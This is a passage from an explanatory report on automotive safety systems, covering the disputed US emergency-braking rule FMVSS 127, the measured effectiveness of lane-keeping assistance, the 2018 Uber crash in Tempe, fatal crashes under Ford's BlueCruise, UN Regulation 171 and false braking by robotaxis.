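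NHTSA answered that the early airbags had to inflate with that much force to meet the standard, whereas nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. It compared false braking to airbag inflators that burst, an engineering failure that carmakers must fix whatever the cause. The argument is convincing for bridges and shadows, which a better system could recognise, but less convincing for a pedestrian who stops at the kerb. If a car has to brake before anyone can know whether the pedestrian will stop, the requirement itself causes some unnecessary braking.

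Unlike fixed tests, defect investigations can examine any situation that drivers report. But they can be very slow, as the Nissan and Honda cases show. A car with a badly chosen threshold could be on the road for years before a recall.

NHTSA declined to define when a collision is "imminent" because it leaves the timing of braking to the manufacturer. The standard therefore doesn't set a threshold directly, but a system that brakes too late will fail the tests.

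### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

NHTSA's reply clarified some details, including the warning requirements, but kept the no-contact rule and the September 2029 deadline. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law-firm article on the dispute, quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, calling the rule "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety.

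On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later, the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the changes it had made in November, but the deadline for carmakers stayed in place. In February, the court agreed to pause the case while the government reviewed the rule, and the case was still paused in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

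On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032, because 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid progress as evidence that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, for example, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run had risen from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. The two sets of results are compatible because the standard includes faster tests and tests in the dark.

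Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical, police and insurance groups, opposes the change. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), president Cathy Chase calls it "an unnecessary delay" that puts road users at further risk. She argues that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also says NHTSA should not weaken the rule's requirements.

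The 90% figure doesn't show that carmakers could meet the standard by 2029, because they built many of those systems to pass the much easier tests in the voluntary commitment. But if the standard works as NHTSA expects, a two-year delay would do harm, because cars sold in that time could stay on the road for decades with weaker systems.

The delay is only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline still applies. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. A later deadline would leave the speeds at which cars must avoid contact unchanged and give carmakers more time to improve their sensors and software. But NHTSA is also asking for data on whether the requirements are practicable, how often AEB brakes falsely and how dangerous unexpected braking is, and those data could support changes to the tests.

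Carmakers could supply much of this information from their cars' records, but they have reason to be cautious about sharing it. Although records of frequent false braking would support their case against the standard, they could also become evidence in a defect investigation.

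## Lane-keeping correction and how drivers respond to it

Lane-keeping assistance involves the same trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary interventions as AEB. This trade-off is harder for lane systems because drivers cross lane lines on purpose every day, so the correction has to be gentle and easy to override. Lane-keeping assistance also prevents a much smaller share of the crashes it targets. In the November 2025 PARTS study, cars with lane departure warning and lane-keeping assistance had about 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, while AEB cut rear-end crashes by 49%.

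### How the car detects and corrects a drift

A forward-facing camera finds the painted lines, and software works out how far the tyres are from the nearest line and how quickly that distance is shrinking. If the driver hasn't signalled and doesn't seem to be leaving the lane on purpose, the car warns the driver, steers back, or does both. Some cars correct their path by braking the wheels on one side instead of steering.

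The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets minimum requirements for new cars in the EU. On a straight, dry road with clear markings, the car must not go more than 30 cm over a solid line. This applies to cars drifting sideways at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second when travelling at 70 to 100 km/h, and at 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second when travelling faster than that, up to 130 km/h.

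Lane-keeping corrects slow drifts. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 cm to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it reaches the line after 1.7 seconds and is 30 cm over it 0.6 seconds later. At 100 km/h, a car drifting at that rate is pointing only one degree away from the direction of the road.

The braking formula also applies to sideways motion. A car drifting at speed *u* with a distance *y* remaining needs a sideways acceleration of *u*²/(2*y*) to stop the drift. For a drift of 0.5 metres per second and a distance of 30 cm, that is about 0.4 m/s², less than a twentieth of the deceleration in full braking.

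Keeping a car in its lane is much harder on a bend, and the performance requirements cover only straight roads. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 100 km/h just before a bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the car goes straight on. It reaches the line after about a second, moving sideways at 1.6 metres per second relative to the lane. Keeping it within 30 cm of the line would then take a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s², which is close to a hard swerve. SAE's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2016), guidance from an engineering society, lists slippery roads, tight curves and high sideways speed as conditions in which a correction may not be possible.

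The system also needs lane markings. The EU rule doesn't require it to work on roads without them, and for dashed lines it requires only a warning. Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, and the Commission says current technology has particular difficulty detecting whether a crossing is intentional. The Commission feared that unnecessary corrections would lead drivers to switch the system off. A car can therefore meet the rule without steering back when its driver drifts over a dashed centre line towards oncoming traffic.

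### How easily the driver can override it

Under the EU rule, drivers must be able to override the correction with no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. ANCAP, the Australasian crash-testing programme, has a stricter limit of 3.5 newton-metres of torque. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that is about 18 newtons, a little less than the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

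A low limit on the torque needed to override lane-keeping makes sense because the driver may be crossing the line to avoid a cyclist or a pothole. One driver complained to ANCAP that the car would "actively try to drive you into obstacles". Deylen, Terrell and colleagues investigated such complaints in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, using 655 track tests of 28 vehicles by ANCAP and Euro NCAP. Some of the cars drivers had complained about needed more than 3.5 newton-metres to override. One car repeatedly corrected its course because of a construction seam in the tarmac.

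Deylen and colleagues found that cars also differ in what they do after the first correction. Some return gradually to the middle of the lane, and others straighten up in stages. A third group does little or nothing more. The steering stays slightly turned, so the car heads for the opposite edge of the lane, often moving sideways faster than its lane-keeping system can handle. An alert driver will straighten the wheel, but if the driver is asleep, the car may leave the road on that side.

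### What the PARTS study found

PARTS compared cars that had different combinations of lane systems with cars that had none. The table shows the reduction in single-vehicle road departures, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Lane systems | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5% to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7% to 9.4%) |
| Warning and lane-keeping | 5.3% (3.1% to 7.4%) | 9.2% (5.1% to 13.2%) |
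| Warning, lane-keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3% to 7.4%) | 10.6% (4.9% to 15.9%) |

Warning alone had no statistically significant effect, but its interval overlaps with the one for warning plus lane-keeping, so the study doesn't prove that adding lane-keeping makes a difference. PARTS found the largest benefit in cars that also had lane centring, the only group with a significant reduction at every injury level. Their reduction for fatal and serious injuries was 12% (interval 0.9% to 21.2%). Lane centring may add some protection in the more serious crashes, but its own contribution is uncertain because the intervals with and without it overlap widely.

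The cars with warning and lane-keeping but no lane centring had 29,414 road-departure crashes. If the 5.3% estimate is right, the systems prevented another 1,600 or so, compared with roughly 111,000 rear-end crashes prevented by AEB. But road departures are much deadlier. They accounted for 40% of US fatal crashes in 2014, according to IIHS's *Drivers who drift from lane and crash often dozing or ill* (2016), so even a small reduction could save many lives.

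### Why earlier studies found larger effects

*Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) found that cars with lane departure warning had 11% fewer relevant crashes and 21% fewer with injuries, though the injury result narrowly missed statistical significance. Before Cicchino adjusted for who was driving, the reductions were 18% and 24%, so part of the apparent benefit came from the kind of people who owned these cars.

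The study also reports an 86% reduction in fatal crashes, but that figure deserves little weight. There were too few fatal crashes to adjust for differences between drivers, and a handful more or fewer could have changed the result a lot.

Cicchino counted sideswipes and head-on collisions as well as single-vehicle crashes, while PARTS counted only single vehicles leaving the road. The broader category would show a larger effect if warnings work better against sideswipes, perhaps because a car drifting within a busy road has more time before it hits something. Cicchino also used crash rates per insured vehicle year for cars on which the warning was optional, and the adjustments may not have removed all the differences between buyers who chose it and those who didn't.

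The largest estimate comes from a study of Volvos in Sweden. *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (2017) reported a 53% reduction in head-on and single-vehicle crashes that injured the driver. That figure covers only roads with speed limits of 70 to 120 km/h and no ice or snow, where the systems are most likely to work. For all roads and conditions, the reduction was 30%.

Of the 1,853 cars in the Swedish study, 157 had a lane system, and only 11 of those could steer. The lower confidence limit was 11% for the selected roads and 6% for all roads. The true effect across all roads could therefore be close to the 9.2% that PARTS found for injury crashes with warning and lane-keeping. PARTS has a much larger sample, so its estimates are the better guide to the average American car, but the Swedish result suggests that lane systems may work considerably better in good conditions.

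### Drivers who switch the system off

Some of the difference between the American and Swedish results may come from drivers turning the system off. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early check of Hondas brought in for service. Only a third had lane departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* reports that lane systems were on in 51% of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers observed in 2016.

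According to IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017), Cicchino estimated that the American results would have matched the earlier, larger ones if drivers had always kept the warning on. The arithmetic is plausible, because if the warning was on in half the cars and off in the rest, a measured 21% reduction in injury crashes means a reduction of about 42% when it was on. However, nobody knows how often drivers in the earlier studies kept it on.

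Drivers now switch lane systems off much less often. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked 2,384 vehicles at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Lane systems were on in 87% of them, with manufacturers ranging from 56% to 99%. That 87% consists of 76% in which the car could steer back into its lane and 11% in which only the warning was on (IIHS, *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, 2024). AEB was on in 93% of the vehicles whose owners could turn it off permanently.

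Annoyance is a main reason drivers turn warnings off. Lane warnings sound much more often than collision warnings in normal driving, partly because many people change lanes without signalling, which the car can mistake for a drift. Newer cars often vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping, and many put the off switch in a menu instead of on a button. Drivers are more likely to keep lane warnings on in cars with either feature.

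Better corrections may also encourage drivers to leave the system on. In road tests reported in *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes*, Reagan, Cicchino and Montalbano (2018) found that Volvo and Chevrolet systems, which more drivers kept on, steered earlier than others and more often kept the car from going more than 35 cm over the line. Steering earlier means intervening when a crash is less certain, but these drivers didn't seem to mind.

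The EU rule makes it harder to turn off the whole system. The driver must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system comes back on the next time the car starts. Drivers can silence the warning sound without turning off the steering correction.

Drivers switching off their lane systems can't explain most of the gap between those systems and AEB. If the systems were on in only 51% of the equipped cars in the PARTS study, the measured 5.3% would correspond to about 10% when they were on. If only a third were on, it would be 16%, still far below AEB's 49%. PARTS found no significant improvement between model years 2015 to 2019 and 2020 to 2023, although it could easily have missed an increase from, say, 4% to 7%.

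### Drivers who can't take back control

Lane-keeping assistance is usually unlatched, so it gives control back as soon as it has corrected the drift. This works for a driver who glanced at a phone, but not for one who has fallen asleep or passed out.

Cicchino and Zuby (2017), in *Prevalence of driver physical factors leading to unintentional lane departure crashes*, studied 631 American crashes from 2005 to 2007 in which a driver drifted out of the lane. Investigators had interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and read medical records. In 17% of the crashes the driver was asleep, and in another 17% the driver was incapacitated in some other way, for example by a seizure, a heart attack or drugs. These two groups made up 42% of the crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

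Another 13% of the drivers in all the crashes had a different physical problem, such as a high blood alcohol level, that might have kept them from regaining full control. The true shares may be higher, because the data exclude crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when many drivers fall asleep.

A correction may only delay the crash for these drivers. Suppose it sends a car back across a 3.5-metre lane at 0.3 metres per second. With 1.7 metres of free width to cross, the car reaches the other line in less than six seconds. The system can correct it again, but the car is still travelling at full speed with nobody steering, and it will eventually reach a sharp bend or a stretch without markings. Unlike AEB, which can stop the car, lane-keeping leaves it moving and dependent on the driver. In Simplex terms, the backup keeps the car safe for only a few seconds and then returns control to a primary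 controller that may have stopped working.

Repeated drifts are a useful sign that something is wrong. Under the EU rule, if the car corrects a second drift within three minutes and the driver doesn't steer during the correction, the car must sound an alarm. At the third correction, the alarm must last at least ten seconds longer. IIHS's *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving* compares lane departure warning to a rumble strip that jolts drivers awake. The alarm could likewise wake a dozing driver, but it wouldn't help one who has had a stroke.

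Cicchino and Zuby suggest combining lane-keeping with a system that monitors the driver and can take the car safely off the road. Some systems instead depend on the driver's hands. Honda's system, which helps keep the car in the middle of its lane, doesn't work if the driver lets go of the wheel, according to *About Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*.

### How much of the gap these problems explain

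Incapacitated drivers account for about a third of drift crashes, so they can't explain the whole gap either. The effect is also small because many road departures don't begin with a drift. PARTS counted cars that ran off the road, hit fixed objects or rolled over while going straight or rounding a curve. Some of those drivers had probably skidded or swerved to avoid an animal, and a system that gently corrects drifts could not have helped them. By contrast, nearly every rear-end crash is the kind that AEB is meant to prevent.

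Sternlund, a researcher at the Swedish Transport Administration, examined 100 fatal head-on and single-vehicle crashes and found that 51 began with a vehicle drifting. Lane departure warning might have prevented 33 to 38 of them, depending on whether crashes involving excessive speeding are included.

A rough calculation combines the three problems. Suppose half of road departures begin with a drift, two-thirds of the drifting drivers could take back control, and the correction is on in 51% to 76% of equipped cars. If it then prevented 49% of the remaining crashes, as AEB does with rear-end crashes, the overall reduction would be:

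0.5 × 0.67 × (0.51 to 0.76) × 49% = 8% to 12%

PARTS found 5.3% for all crashes and 9.2% for those with moderate or worse injuries. The three problems together could therefore explain most of the gap, although none could alone. The inputs come from different countries and years, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible. Worn markings, low speeds and sharp bends could account for the rest.

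### Control crashes on different roads

The size of the gap also depends on how well PARTS measured exposure. Its control crashes, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, happen mostly in traffic, while a larger share of road departures happen on fast rural roads. PARTS warns that its method, quasi-induced exposure, may therefore work less well for lane systems.

If cars with lane systems did 10% more rural driving, relative to their driving in traffic, than cars without them, they would have 10% more road departures for the same number of control crashes, even if the systems had no effect. The measured odds ratio of 0.947 would then mean a true ratio of 0.947/1.1, or 0.86, which is a reduction of 14%. If they did 10% less rural driving, the true ratio would be 1.05, and lane systems would appear to increase crashes by 5%. The same errors would still leave the AEB estimate between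 about 43% and 54%.

PARTS adjusts for the speed limit and the shape of the road, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it. The direction of any remaining bias is unknown. Lane systems may well prevent 10% or more of road departures, or almost none, but no plausible bias of this kind would make them nearly as effective as AEB.

### Whether drivers grow careless

A safety system may also prevent fewer crashes than expected because people rely on it and take more risks. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. The classic evidence concerns antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so the driver can steer while braking hard.

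*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without antilock brakes, so differences between cautious and reckless buyers couldn't distort the result. The two groups had about the same number of crashes, although the types of crash differed. The researchers concluded that less careful driving had cancelled the benefit of the brakes, and they identified six mechanisms, including inattention among drivers who felt safer. A separate comparison found that taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely.

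NHTSA found no such effect. It lent people instrumented cars for two months, with antilock brakes for one month and ordinary brakes for the other. The type of brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance, steering, lane changes or overtaking. With only six cars, the study could have missed a small change. A month may also be too short for people to learn what their brakes can do, whereas taxi drivers drive all day and have more chances to learn.

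Drivers also appear to adapt to systems that control the car continuously. In the simulator study *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, people using adaptive cruise control drove faster and came closer to the vehicle ahead. Drivers tend to lose focus as they get used to partial automation, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

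AEB gives drivers much less to adapt to, because most of them will go years without an emergency intervention. But simply believing that a car has AEB can affect behaviour. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2021) reports a simulator study in which people drove through junctions as another vehicle approached. Those who believed the other vehicle had AEB were just as likely to brake, but braked later. Among novice drivers, the delay appeared only in those who trusted AEB more.

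Crash records put a limit on how much harm such changes can do. The 49% reduction in rear-end crashes already accounts for any crashes that happened because AEB made drivers careless. That figure leaves out other kinds of crash that carelessness could cause, but HLDI counted claims for damage to other people's property from all types of crash and found fewer for Mazdas with AEB. If AEB makes drivers less careful, the harm is probably much smaller than the benefit.

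Lane-keeping is more likely than emergency braking to make drivers careless because they feel it working far more often. Someone who has learned that the car will correct a drift may look at a phone for longer. If so, carelessness could have offset part of a larger benefit, leaving the 5.3% reduction, but crash records would look the same if the correction were simply weak. Researchers could tell the two apart by repeating NHTSA's experiment with lane-keeping on for one month and off for the next, and recording where the drivers look.

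## Emergency braking when a computer is driving

When software drives a car, AEB can stay on, but engineers have to decide which system's braking command takes priority. In Uber's self-driving test cars, the factory-fitted AEB turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. One of those cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Many cars on sale today keep AEB on while partial automation steers and controls the speed, and a UN rule forbids such systems from suppressing AEB.

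### The crash in Tempe

The test car was a Volvo XC90 with extra sensors and driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at night when a woman walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

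The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

The delay turned an easy stop into a very hard one. The recorded speeds put the car about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when braking at a little over 4 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and had to brake at more than 8 m/s² to stop.

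Uber had limited how hard its software could brake, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking could build up. If an emergency called for braking beyond these limits, the software held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car still could not avoid the crash within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

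Uber said it added the one-second wait because it was worried about false alarms. Without the wait, the car in Tempe would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. Braking could build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, longer than the time left. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² each second. With that limit and no wait, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual crash.

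### What Volvo's AEB might have done

Volvo's AEB worked normally when a person was driving but was turned off under computer control. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for turning it off. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritize between the two systems if both sent braking commands. In Simplex terms, the car had two controllers but no decision logic to choose between them.

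Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on. It tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle, and assumed that the driver did nothing. AEB slowed the car enough for her to walk clear of its path in 17 of them, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system, as recorded | Volvo's systems, as simulated |
|---|---|---|
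| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Predicts a bicycle travelling in the next lane | Warns the driver |
| 1.4 | Predicts an unknown, stationary object | Brakes |
| 1.2 | Recognises the emergency, holds back braking | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown | |

The simulation assumed that Volvo's sensors worked perfectly and recognised the pedestrian as soon as she was fully in view, 50 metres away. Uber's sensors detected her too, but its software failed to recognise her and predict her path, the step that Volvo's simulation assumed would work. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph, at or just above the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian system.

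A track test by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, gives better evidence. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's AEB would therefore probably have made the crash much less severe, and might have prevented it.

Uber's cars had a laser scanner, eight radars and 11 cameras, far more sensors than Volvo's system used. But in emergencies, Uber's software braked less readily and less hard than Volvo's AEB. The NTSB concluded that turning off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection.

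When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's warning and AEB on. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority in different circumstances when both brake. It also removed the one-second wait and let its software brake hard to soften a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those tests are weak evidence about false braking at 45 mph, where the software has to judge hazards from further away.

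In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. A better primary controller could therefore have prevented this crash without a checker. But Uber's engineers fixed the faults in the original software only after the crash exposed them, and a checker is meant to protect against faults that nobody has found yet.

### The operator as the checker

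With Volvo's AEB off, only the operator could brake hard when Uber's software did not. The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds, and NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was streaming a video on a phone. They looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

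NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as one of the contributing factors. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People find it hard to keep watching when they go long periods without having to intervene, an effect NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two and added a camera system that chimes when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

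An emergency braking system acts only in the situations its designers built it for. A person can understand a much wider range of situations but, unlike the system, can get bored and stop paying attention. In Tempe, Uber relied entirely on the person.

### Whether partial automation prevents more crashes

Drivers of ordinary cars have a similar job when they use partial automation, because they have to watch the road and correct the car. In theory, partial automation could prevent crashes that AEB doesn't, because a car that always keeps a safe gap has fewer emergencies.

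Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tested the idea by comparing cars with partial automation to cars that had only AEB or lane-keeping. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. The study used police-reported crashes in 17 US states and estimated mileage from odometer readings. It counted only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, on motorways and other limited-access roads, where people mostly use it.

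The same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less served as a check. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and Nissan's system steers below 37 mph only when following another vehicle. If partial automation was preventing the crashes, the benefit should have mostly disappeared on these roads.

| Effect of adding partial automation | Limited-access roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
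|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −43% (−59% to −20%) |
| Nissan, lane departures | −25% (−44% to 0%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departures | −11% (−32% to +17%) | no significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes on motorways, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains it. Better headlights are one possible explanation. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. People who paid extra for the system may also have driven more carefully.

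If the difference on slow roads reflects everything except partial automation, dividing the rear-end crash ratio on motorways (0.74) by the ratio on slow roads (0.57) estimates the effect of partial automation alone. The result is 1.3, which would mean more crashes with partial automation, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.0, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or some harm.

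HLDI's earlier studies of the same cars used insurance claims of all kinds. Nissans with AEB and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced these claims further. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with AEB and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. Cicchino found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better AEB system, which may explain the larger reduction. Their system combined radar with a camera, while the basic version used radar alone and on some models worked only up to 35 mph.

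None of these studies could tell whether partial automation was on when a car crashed. Use varies widely. In one study that Cicchino cites, Super Cruise was never used in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it, and drivers who used it had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on suitable roads. If a system prevented 20% of crashes when on, and was on for 40% of the miles, it would reduce crashes by only 8%. The BMW interval is far too wide to rule out an effect that small.

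Even a very good partial automation system could affect only a small share of crashes. Rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstate motorways made up 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021. If drivers used partial automation for half of their miles on those roads, it could affect at most 3% of all crashes, including some that AEB and lane-keeping already prevent.

Studies of other brands haven't found a clear benefit either. Researchers who compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in relevant crashes on motorways. Another researcher adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The Nissan and BMW systems are early designs. Newer ones may perform better, but there is no good crash evidence yet that they do.

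### When cruise control, AEB and the driver all fail

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that a car with both AEB and partial automation can still fail to brake. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode, which Ford calls BlueCruise. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), one hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio at 75 mph (120 km/h), killing that car's driver. The other hit one of two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked in either crash.

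BlueCruise's cruise control could not have helped at those speeds, because above 65 mph it ignores any stationary vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid braking unnecessarily for signs, bridges and other fixed objects. Ford's owner's manual warns that cruise control has limits, but doesn't specifically mention this one.

AEB has no such speed cut-off for vehicles ahead, but it brakes only if the radar and camera together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark. In both crashes, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier and may also have hidden it until late. A car braking at 9 m/s² from 75 mph needs 62 metres to stop.

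The drivers were the remaining safeguard. NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. A camera in the car checks where the driver is looking, but a brief glance at the road resets its timer, so a driver can look away repeatedly without an alert. The camera also can't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

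AEB doesn't add much protection if it fails in the same situations as the cruise control. Cicchino notes that partial automation uses similar sensors to AEB and has the same limitations. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, a fast approach to a stationary car at night was hard for both AEB and the cruise control, when the driver had come to rely on them.

The NTSB says the new American standard, FMVSS 127, covers this type of crash. However, the standard's tests with a stationary vehicle only go up to 62 mph, so a car could pass them and still hit a stopped car at 75 mph.

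### What the UN rule requires

Ford lets drivers turn AEB off for the rest of a trip, and BlueCruise still works when they do. The NTSB recommended that Ford make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only with AEB on. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including which safety systems should run at the same time. Tesla's AEB keeps running while its driving systems are in use.

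*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission that administers international vehicle rules, requires cars with partially automated driving systems to also have AEB and either lane departure warning or a system that prevents lane departures. While the driving system is active, it may not deactivate or suppress the braking of an emergency system that is on. It may suppress emergency steering in some cases, presumably because two systems steering at once could conflict.

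This makes AEB a checker with authority over the driving system. Uber's test cars had no such checker. However, the rule protects only emergency systems that are already on. It doesn't clearly stop a driver from turning AEB off and then using partial automation, as Ford allows in the United States.

Under Regulation 171, the driver also remains a checker and must be able to override the driving system at any time. The car has to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly strong warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must come to a safe stop. Lane-keeping assistance, by contrast, usually returns control to the driver, who may be unconscious.

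According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts were working on a second series of amendments to the regulation in March 2026 and sent a proposal to a vote that June. The requirements described here come from the original 2024 text.

### Driverless cars that brake too hard

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to cancel false braking. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three crashes in which other vehicles ran into Cruise cars that had braked hard. The Cruise cars had been reacting to vehicles approaching quickly from behind. In August 2024 Cruise recalled almost 1,200 cars to update their software, and NHTSA closed the investigation.

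Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two motorcyclists hit the back of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and again the remedy was new software.

Braking is a poor response to a vehicle approaching from behind, because it closes the gap faster. As a backup action, braking keeps the car safe only when the danger is ahead and the traffic behind has room to stop.

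Both investigations concerned the automated driving system as a whole, so they don't give a rate of false braking for a separate checker. A count of rear-end crashes can also make a driverless car's braking look worse than it is. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in about 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of those may have involved unnecessary braking, but if a car rarely hits anything, most of its crashes will be ones in which another vehicle hits it.

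Data on Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, show the same pattern. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Driverless-car companies must report even minor incidents, so the researchers read each description and kept only those incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

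Every rear-end crash between two vehicles involves one striking the other, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck about equally often. Given the two reductions, Waymo's cars were therefore hit from behind about seven times as often as they hit another vehicle from behind. They were still hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers were, so frequent dangerous braking is unlikely in the cars studied, although the ratio alone could suggest that they brake too much.

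### Designs that pair a learned driver with a separate safety layer

Nvidia has announced a design close to textbook Simplex for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car with partial automation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described it at the CES trade show in January 2026. A neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions does most of the driving. A conventionally engineered driving system runs alongside it and takes control when a safety evaluator's confidence in the network's plan is too low.

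Unlike AEB, this backup can steer and keep driving as well as brake, so it can take over earlier and more gently. But it is also much more complicated than a command to brake, and so harder to verify. Its independence depends on what the two systems share. If both rely on the same camera image, a pedestrian who doesn't show up in it is invisible to both. The evaluator also needs a threshold for switching, and as with AEB, the trade-off is between acting too late and acting unnecessarily.

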